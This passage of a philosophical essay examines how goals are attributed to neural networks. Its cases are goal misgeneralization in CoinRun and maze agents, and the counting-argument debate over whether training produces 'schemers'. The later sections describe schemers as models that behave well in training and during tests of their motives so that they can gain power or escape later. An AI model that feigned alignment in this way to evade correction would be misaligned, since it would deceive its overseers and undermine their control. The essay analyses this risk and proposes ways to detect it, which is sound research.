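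Teleological theories try to allow for error by appealing to function. On Ruth Millikan's version, the state represents food, because snapping helped the frog's ancestors survive only when it caught food. Snapping at the pellet is then a mistake. Karen Neander argues that the state represents small dark moving things, because detecting them is the function of that part of the frog's visual system. Both appeal to the same evolutionary history. If small dark moving things were nearly always food, the ancestors that detected them also caught food, so we can't determine which description is right by counting the ancestors' successes.

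Training history leaves the same ambiguity when the candidate goals coincided. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. Each time it earned a reward, it had reached something red as well as a door. If it later encounters blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, we can't tell from its past rewards whether it was pursuing doors or red things.

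There are two ways to break the tie, and both have a drawback. We could appeal to the reward function, which depends on doors and not colours. A blue door would have earned a reward in training, while a red chair would not. But then an agent that skilfully heads for red chairs would still have the goal of reaching doors and would just be mistaken about what doors look like. This would make goal misgeneralization impossible by definition, as would treating an agent as rational for its training conditions.

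Alternatively, we could ask which feature actually guided the agent to its rewards. This leaves open the possibility that the agent learned the wrong goal. But to identify the feature, we would have to vary colour and shape separately and see which one the agent's internal states follow. That experiment is on the finished network and doesn't use its training history.

Mini and colleagues' channels followed the cheese when it moved, so they don't represent the top-right corner. They might still represent anything that looks like the cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. They argue that the environment partly defines a goal, so a system's internal states need not encode it completely. If they are right, we could decode everything inside the mouse and still not know whether it seeks cheese.

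### Whether a system would have adapted

Zachary Kenton and colleagues use history in another way in *Discovering Agents* (2022). They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. Suppose a mouse steps right to reach some cheese. If the floor were built so that stepping left carried the mouse to the right, a mouse that is an agent would learn to step left. A ball that rolls to the right is not an agent under this definition, because it has no behaviour to adapt.

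Kenton and colleagues express this with causal diagrams. The diagrams include the usual variables, such as the mouse's move and its final position, and also variables for the rules that determine them. An experimenter changes the rule that links moves to positions and checks whether the rule for choosing moves changes in response. The test therefore depends on what would have happened under other conditions, which a record of actual behaviour doesn't show.

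A network with fixed parameters can adapt only to a limited extent, so the natural way to apply the test is to change the game and retrain the network. If we swapped the effects of the left and right buttons in CoinRun, the retrained agent would presumably press the other button. If we varied the coin's position, the retrained agent would usually go to the coin, as Langosco and colleagues' agents did. Judged by how they adapt, the network and training process together seem to pursue the coin, although the finished policy, which no longer learns, continues to run right.

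Which goal we attribute to a network depends on whether we treat training as part of the system. To predict what a network will do without further training, we should study the finished policy. If the network will keep learning from rewards after its release, we should study the larger system that includes training, and the network's behaviour may drift back towards whatever earns reward.

### Detecting goals across networks

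Most of these studies took weeks of human attention to one or a few networks. A general detector of goals would be more useful. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss an attempt to build one by Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera, who trained classifiers on the activations of networks that had learned from either sparse feedback, which rewards only occasional outcomes, or dense feedback, which guides almost every step. Xu and Rivera treat sparse feedback as a sign of goal-directedness, so a classifier that recognises its traces should be able to estimate whether a new network is goal-directed.

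Rajcic and Søgaard object that different networks can implement the same goal in very different ways, which philosophers call multiple realizability. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks. They then trained linear and nonlinear classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned, but neither kind did better than chance. They conclude that networks don't directly encode their goals.

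The experiment doesn't support so broad a conclusion. The two tasks were different, so running each network on a few examples should quickly show which it had learned. Raw weights are also hard to compare, because reordering the units in a network's hidden layers changes the weights but not the function. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the inductive bias of their classifiers may explain the failure. Their test also used weights, while Xu and Rivera used activations. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar plan channels, with similar weights for extending paths, in four other independently trained networks, so networks with the same architecture and task can evidently arrive at similar solutions. The objection is stronger when a detector has to carry over to a different architecture or task.

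Rajcic and Søgaard also point to research on mice by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues, who found brain activity that tracks how far an animal has progressed through a task. An animal could guide itself by its progress without representing the particular outcome it is heading for. A network that worked this way would fail every test for a representation of the outcome, although it might reach that outcome reliably.

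The philosopher David Chalmers sets a more ambitious target in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argues that researchers should interpret AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing or wanting something to be the case. The central challenge, which he calls "thought logging", is to build a tool that records all of a system's relevant attitudes over time. Arghal and colleagues describe their probes as work in this spirit.

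Believing that the cheese is on the left and wanting it to be on the left are different attitudes with the same content. A probe that decodes "cheese, left" identifies the content but not the attitude. We have to identify the attitude from how the state behaves: a belief should change with the evidence, while a desire should stay much the same and lead to different actions as beliefs change. By this standard, the channels in Mini and colleagues' maze network are more like beliefs, since they change whenever the cheese moves. If the network has a desire for cheese, we should look for it in the part that makes the network head for the marked location, which stays the same when we edit the location.

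## Whether training selects goals or only functions

If a goal is a separate part of a network, training could have put a different goal there without changing the network's abilities. If a goal is only a description of what the network does, there is no such part to change. One of the best-known arguments about AI risk depends on this difference. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) asks whether AIs will perform well in training in order to gain power later, and calls an AI that does so a schemer. A schemer would pass tests of its motives on purpose, so its good behaviour in training would be weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards. Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train a somewhat better-than-human model that has coherent goals and understands its own situation.

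### The counting argument

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins within an episode, which is the period whose results training takes into account. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Several kinds of model would do well in this training. One wants gold coins within the episode, as intended. Another wants something that nearly always comes with them, and a third wants the reward itself. The last kind is a schemer.
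2. Every kind except the schemer needs a fairly specific goal.
3. A schemer can want almost anything, as long as it wants it far into the future. A model that wants paperclips over all time has a reason to behave well now and seize power later, and so does one that wants staples or happiness.
4. So, of all the goals that lead to good performance in training, more belong to schemers than to non-schemers.
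5. So, other things equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Step 4 is about goals, but step 5 is about what training produces, and training adjusts parameters. To get from step 4 to step 5, we have to assume that training selects among goals, that it is about equally likely to select any of them, and that a network's goal can vary while its abilities stay the same. The paperclip schemer and the staple schemer may give identical outputs throughout training, in which case they would count as one function on the training inputs.

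Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and is unsure how to justify its last step. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but Bob prefers Mexican food, the number of each kind is a poor guide to where he ate. Training may likewise favour one kind of model, however many goals the other kinds could have.

Training might still produce a non-schemer even if schemer goals vastly outnumber the others. Carlsmith imagines that there are 2^100 schemer goals for every other goal that does well in training. If each training step can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to offset this imbalance, and he suggests that a large training run may involve more than a million. But the steps have to favour non-schemers, and steps that only improve performance in training won't do that if schemers perform just as well. He hopes that schemers perform worse, because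 they have to spend some effort working out why they should behave well and looking for chances to escape.

Carlsmith is influenced by a version he does accept, which he calls the hazy counting argument. He reasons that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He admits that the argument is informal and unprincipled.

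### The same count for ordinary learning

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalize. A network that generalizes has to give specific outputs on new inputs, while one that only memorizes its training data can give any output on them. Far more functions therefore memorize than generalize, so by this reasoning training should find one that memorizes.

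One example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) functions answer every training problem correctly. A rough calculation suggests that only about one in 10^185,000,000 of these functions gets even half of the other problems right. Yet the trained network generalized to new problems. The count also implies that wider networks should generalize worse, since they can represent more functions, but they usually generalize better.

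Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalise badly. Belrose and Pope show this with an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for failing on a set of held-out examples. These "poisoned" networks classified the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on test data. Their parameters were often close to those that ordinary training finds.

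Belrose and Pope blame both counts on the principle of indifference, the rule that all possible outcomes get the same probability if there is no reason to favour any. Its answers depend on how we divide up the outcomes. For example, if we divide them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event gets a probability of one half. The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed restricting the principle to variables that are explanatorily fundamental. If X explains Y, we may spread our probability evenly over the values of X, but not over those of Y. Belrose and Pope reject this proposal too, but they see that it could rescue the argument about scheming. If goals explain behaviour, we could count goals but not functions, and the comparison with memorising would fail. So they also argue that goals don't explain behaviour.

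The parody succeeds against the strict argument because it shows that training is much more likely to find some functions that fit the data than others. It is less effective against the hazy argument. In his reply, Carlsmith imagines learning that Bob went golfing last week in a town with ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. We would learn that Bob has preferences, but not which restaurant he likes. Similarly, if training avoids memorising because it favours functions with some property, we need to know what that property is and whether schemers lack it. The property can't just be consistent behaviour on old and new inputs, because a schemer pursues its own goal on both.

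CoinRun provides evidence for both sides. The agent had not just memorised its training levels, yet it ran past the coin, so an agent can generalize well in one respect and still have the wrong goal. But as a reviewer pointed out in a later discussion of Belrose and Pope's post, moving the coin in a few training levels largely fixed the problem. Countless strange policies would also have fitted those levels, and simply counting policies would have led us to expect one of them. The reviewer takes this to show that "many goals fit the training data" is a poor argument by itself. Steven Byrnes replied that CoinRun agents are not capable of scheming. A system that is capable of it could do well in training with nearly any goal, so moving the coin wouldn't rule out other goals.

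### Goal realism and goal reductionism

Belrose and Pope call the view that goals are explanatorily fundamental "goal realism". It fits a picture in which a network contains a "goal slot" and a separate engine that pursues whatever goal is in the slot. On the opposing view, "goal reductionism", a network learns many rules of thumb that different situations activate, and summarising the resulting behaviour as the pursuit of a goal may or may not be useful. Belrose and Pope count Dennett among the philosophers who hold this kind of view.

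Carlsmith uses the phrase "goal slot" but does not claim that networks have one. He distinguishes "clean" goal-directedness, with a separable goal, from "messy" goal-directedness, in which goals, beliefs, abilities and habits are hard to tell apart. Humans are somewhere in between. They can reason about how to do a task they have never met before, but they also take a biscuit because they happened to walk past the jar. He also describes a sceptic who says of a model, "It's a policy." This sceptic grants only that the model gets high reward in training, and makes no prediction that it will act coherently elsewhere. Carlsmith's report sets this objection aside and asks what kind of goals a model would have if it had goals in the strong sense. The counting argument starts from that assumption, so it can't be evidence that training produces such goals.

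One argument against a goal slot is that it would be inefficient. Belrose and Pope quote Beren Millidge, who points out that an engine able to pursue any goal has to store information that is useless for its current goal, and can't take shortcuts that work only for that goal. It is usually better to train a whole network for a task than to assemble it from reusable parts. This is a good reason not to expect a slot in a network with one narrow task, like the CoinRun agent, but a weaker one for a system that has to do thousands of different tasks, because such a system needs much of that information anyway. John Wentworth, commenting on the post, adds that evolution also shaped organisms as wholes, and they still ended up with distinct parts.

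They also argue that an internal objective wouldn't matter even if a system had one. They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for N plans for an operation, scores each by how likely it is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. As N grows, the system ends up choosing plans that exploit flaws in the scoring, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than cunning schemes to prevent lawsuits. The system's internal objective may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour, as the CoinRun agent's value estimator was. But the example depends on a crude scorer that learned from past cases. If the scorer could accurately predict the consequences of plans, a search over enough of them could well find cunning schemes.

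Belrose and Pope also discuss Jerry Fodor's objection to the theory of natural selection, which is that selection can't favour frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at small black dots. They answer that frogs have no goal precise enough for this to be a problem. Evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they were likely to meet, and training only has to do the same for networks. But goal misgeneralization arises in situations that training left out. We may be able to stop asking what the frog is really aiming at, but we still need to know whether it will swallow a small black pellet, just as we need to know what a network will do in situations it wasn't trained on.

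Finally, they claim that an agent's goal can't change unless its behaviour changes in some possible scenario, because any other change of goal would make no practical difference. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that every reward is compatible with every policy, given a suitable planner. Anyone who accepts the claim must say that planner-reward pairs that produce the same policy don't represent different goals, or that some further rule picks out one of them. The claim that other changes of goal make no practical difference also fails once someone modifies the system, as the search program and the lookup table for mazes illustrate.

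### Counting parameters instead of functions

Alex Turner's memo *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) quotes a draft of Belrose and Pope's post but draws a different lesson. Turner thinks both counts fail because they count functions. Many parameter settings can implement one function while very few implement another, so we should ask how much of parameter space leads to scheming. Evan Hubinger, who led the paper on mesa-optimizers, agreed that counting functions is invalid. According to Turner, Hubinger said his own arguments had been about parameter settings, or about a theoretical prior that favours short programs. Turner replies that nobody understands parameter space well enough to make the first argument, and that the second has little to do with neural networks.

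Turner concludes that the counting argument provides almost no evidence, though he doesn't claim that scheming is impossible. His memo covers language models trained to predict text and then lightly trained with human feedback. It explicitly excludes systems trained to act as autonomous agents.

Researchers have since started to measure the quantity Turner asks about. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) start from a trained network and move its parameters in random directions until its outputs change by more than a small amount. They use these distances to estimate the volume of the region where the outputs stay nearly the same, giving more weight to parameter settings that random initialization is more likely to produce. For a language model with 31 million parameters, they estimate a one in 10^360,000,000 chance of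 landing in that region at random.

Scherlis and Belrose also compared a normal image classifier with a poisoned one. By the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller volume, even when measured on training images where the two networks behaved alike. The method is relevant to scheming because a schemer would also behave normally on the training data and differently elsewhere. Scherlis and Belrose hope that such estimates may eventually help to detect schemers.

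But their poisoned network was bad at classifying new images, whereas a schemer would be competent. The poisoned network also had the larger volume for much of training, and they don't know how close their estimates are to the true values. In addition, the method measures the region around only one network. To find the probability of scheming, we would have to add up the volumes of all the regions in which networks scheme. Schemers can have many goals, so there may be many such regions. If so, their number matters again, but only in combination with their sizes.

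### Weighting by simplicity

Byrnes argues that counting and simplicity arguments are two forms of the same argument. Suppose a string of N bits specifies a system, and a design fixes only k of them. The other N − k bits can take any values, so 2^(N−k) strings implement the design, which is a share of 2^(−k) of all strings. A simpler design fixes fewer bits, so more strings implement it. Counting this way predicts that networks will generalise if the general rule is shorter than a list of memorised answers. The parody therefore doesn't apply to this kind of counting, which might still favour schemers.

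The result would depend on whether the intended goal takes more bits to specify than the machinery for scheming, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a capable planner already exists and that specifying the intended goal takes 40 further bits. A schemer needs 30 further bits of machinery for playing along in training, and with that machinery it can have almost any goal. The intended design then has a share of 2^(−40) and all schemers together have about 2^(−30), so schemers are favoured by 1,024 to 1. If the machinery takes 50 bits instead, the intended goal is favoured by 1,024 to 1. The number of schemer goals makes no difference, because the shares of all possible goals add up to 1 whether there are a thousand or a trillion.

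The reviewer asked what counting adds once we weight by simplicity. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. Similarly, the example with bits depends on how many bits the schemer's extra machinery takes compared with specifying the intended goal. Carlsmith suspects that schemers' goals are only slightly simpler. A capable model has to represent concepts like honesty and human values whatever its goals, so a schemer can be simpler only in how it uses those concepts to guide its motivation. He also thinks that the extra reasoning a schemer has to do probably outweighs this advantage. Byrnes accepts that deception takes more computation than honesty, but says this evidence against scheming might be tiny.

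Program length is also only one way to assign weights. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares the problem to Bertrand's paradox, in which we inscribe an equilateral triangle in a circle and choose a chord of the circle at random. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we choose its two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. "At random" has no definite meaning until we say how we choose the chord. Similarly, describing future systems by their goals is one of many ways to divide up the possibilities, and it may make some outcomes look more common than they are.

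A commenter on that post objected that desirable goals would be a tiny share of the possibilities under nearly any way of dividing them, unless someone built specific information about those goals into the weights. The post's author replied that, of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, but evolution produces clever animals with legs quite easily. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, similarly argues that training starts from human data and existing systems and doesn't draw from all possible minds.

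These replies show that a small share of possibilities needn't mean a small probability, but not that training selects for the intended goal as reliably as evolution selects for legs. Legs helped animals in the environments where they evolved, whereas a schemer and a model with the intended goal may do equally well in training.

### A search with a replaceable target

Wentworth thinks that Belrose and Pope refute a common but mediocre version of the counting argument, and that a better version works. He thinks networks generalize because training favours compressed solutions, as singular learning theory suggests. A general-purpose search is a compressed way to solve many problems, because one procedure replaces a separate solution for each. If training favours such a search, which can accept many different targets, then it also favours something like a goal slot.

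He defines general-purpose search by its function, which is to take a description of any problem from a fairly broad class and solve it. He expects its internal structure to follow from how problems break down. People solve a large problem by dividing it into smaller ones and applying the same methods to each, so the search has to keep changing its target.

This is a hypothesis, and Wentworth himself doubts, with low confidence, that such a search saves space in current architectures. He expects most of the danger to come from architectures that differ in important ways. One of the post's two authors replied that nobody has defined "search" precisely enough to show that networks are biased towards it. That author also suspects that most internal search is harmless, and that a system could pursue power without it.

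Even if the hypothesis is right, we can't use it alone to predict which target a system will have. A search that solves subproblems receives its targets from the rest of the system. In a language model, the prompt may supply the main target too, in which case training would have selected a function from prompts to targets rather than a single goal. To defend the counting argument, we would then need a further reason to think that some lasting target remains when the prompt doesn't specify one, and that training doesn't determine what that target is.

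Wentworth also suggests that goal reductionism is probably mostly right about language models and wrong about humans. In Carlsmith's example of the human case, someone buys a plane ticket because they want to go to New York, and they represent both that goal and how the ticket helps to achieve it. It would be odd to say that the goal merely summarises the purchase. A network could also represent a goal and act because of it, and a model that writes out a plan and follows it may come close to this. Reductionism may therefore be true of some systems and not others, and this could change as developers train models on longer tasks.

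### Arguments that follow the path of training

Carlsmith objects that Belrose and Pope left out two arguments for scheming that don't simply count the possible results of training. His report presents both as stories about the order in which things happen.

In the first story, a model acquires a long-term goal early on, because pursuing it happens to earn reward. Later the model learns that it is in training, and the goal gives it a reason to do what training rewards. Carlsmith considers the early long-term goal one of the weaker parts of this story, since training doesn't reward a model for caring about anything beyond the episode. Developers could also try to train such goals away before the model understands its situation, though they might not think of all of them.

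In the second story, the model understands its situation while pursuing its goal still earns less than the maximum reward. Training then changes the goal to the nearest one that earns more. If the model's goal is to get gold coins within the episode, the nearest might be to get gold coins over all time, which would make the model a schemer. But training works through small changes that increase reward, so each step towards the new goal would have to increase it. Carlsmith regards this as a relatively strong objection. The story also relies partly on there being many schemer goals, which makes it more likely that one is nearby.

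Both stories still assume that a model can keep its abilities whether or not training changes its goal. If goals and abilities are mixed together, turning a model into a schemer is harder, and the schemer may perform worse. Carlsmith compares two workers on a factory farm. Fred enjoys the work, while Bob loves animals and wants the wages to donate to animal charities. Bob will probably do the job less well, however hard he tries, because his compassion affects how he handles the animals. If schemers are like Bob, training may select against them because they perform worse.

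### The worry restated without goals

Even if reductionism is true of a network, we can describe scheming as a pattern of outputs in which the network does what its developers want in training and whenever they could correct it, and takes steps to gain power when they couldn't. This description predicts what the network would do in a separating case, and the prediction is just as alarming without the word "goal".

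Reductionism removes two reasons to predict scheming. It leaves no separate goal to vary, so we can no longer argue that the goal could have been almost anything. Nor can we assume that the network will act coherently across many new situations, as it would if a single goal were guiding it. Someone who expects scheming has to explain why training would produce this particular pattern of outputs.

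Belrose and Pope expect a network to imitate its training data, and so to pursue goals in new situations that are like the goals the data illustrate. They acknowledge that which of the conflicting patterns in the data will dominate off-distribution is an open question. They also argue that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that it could escape. This is the right kind of argument because it is about functions, but a language model already has to change its answer when someone adds the word "not", so the bias can't be very strict. Their estimate that the probability of scheming is perhaps 0.1% or less seems too confident, given how much they leave open.

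If goals are components, experimenters should be able to redirect a system across many tasks with one edit, not just change its route through a maze. The counting argument also predicts that, if training leaves the goal open, copies of a network trained from different random starting values should end up with many different goals, even when they behave alike in training. Experimenters could check this by testing the copies in cases where the candidate goals would lead to different behaviour. If most copies pursue the same unintended goal, a shared inductive bias is a more likely cause than the number of goals available. The test can't rely on behaviour alone if the copies are capable of scheming, because schemers with different goals might all recognise the test and act alike.
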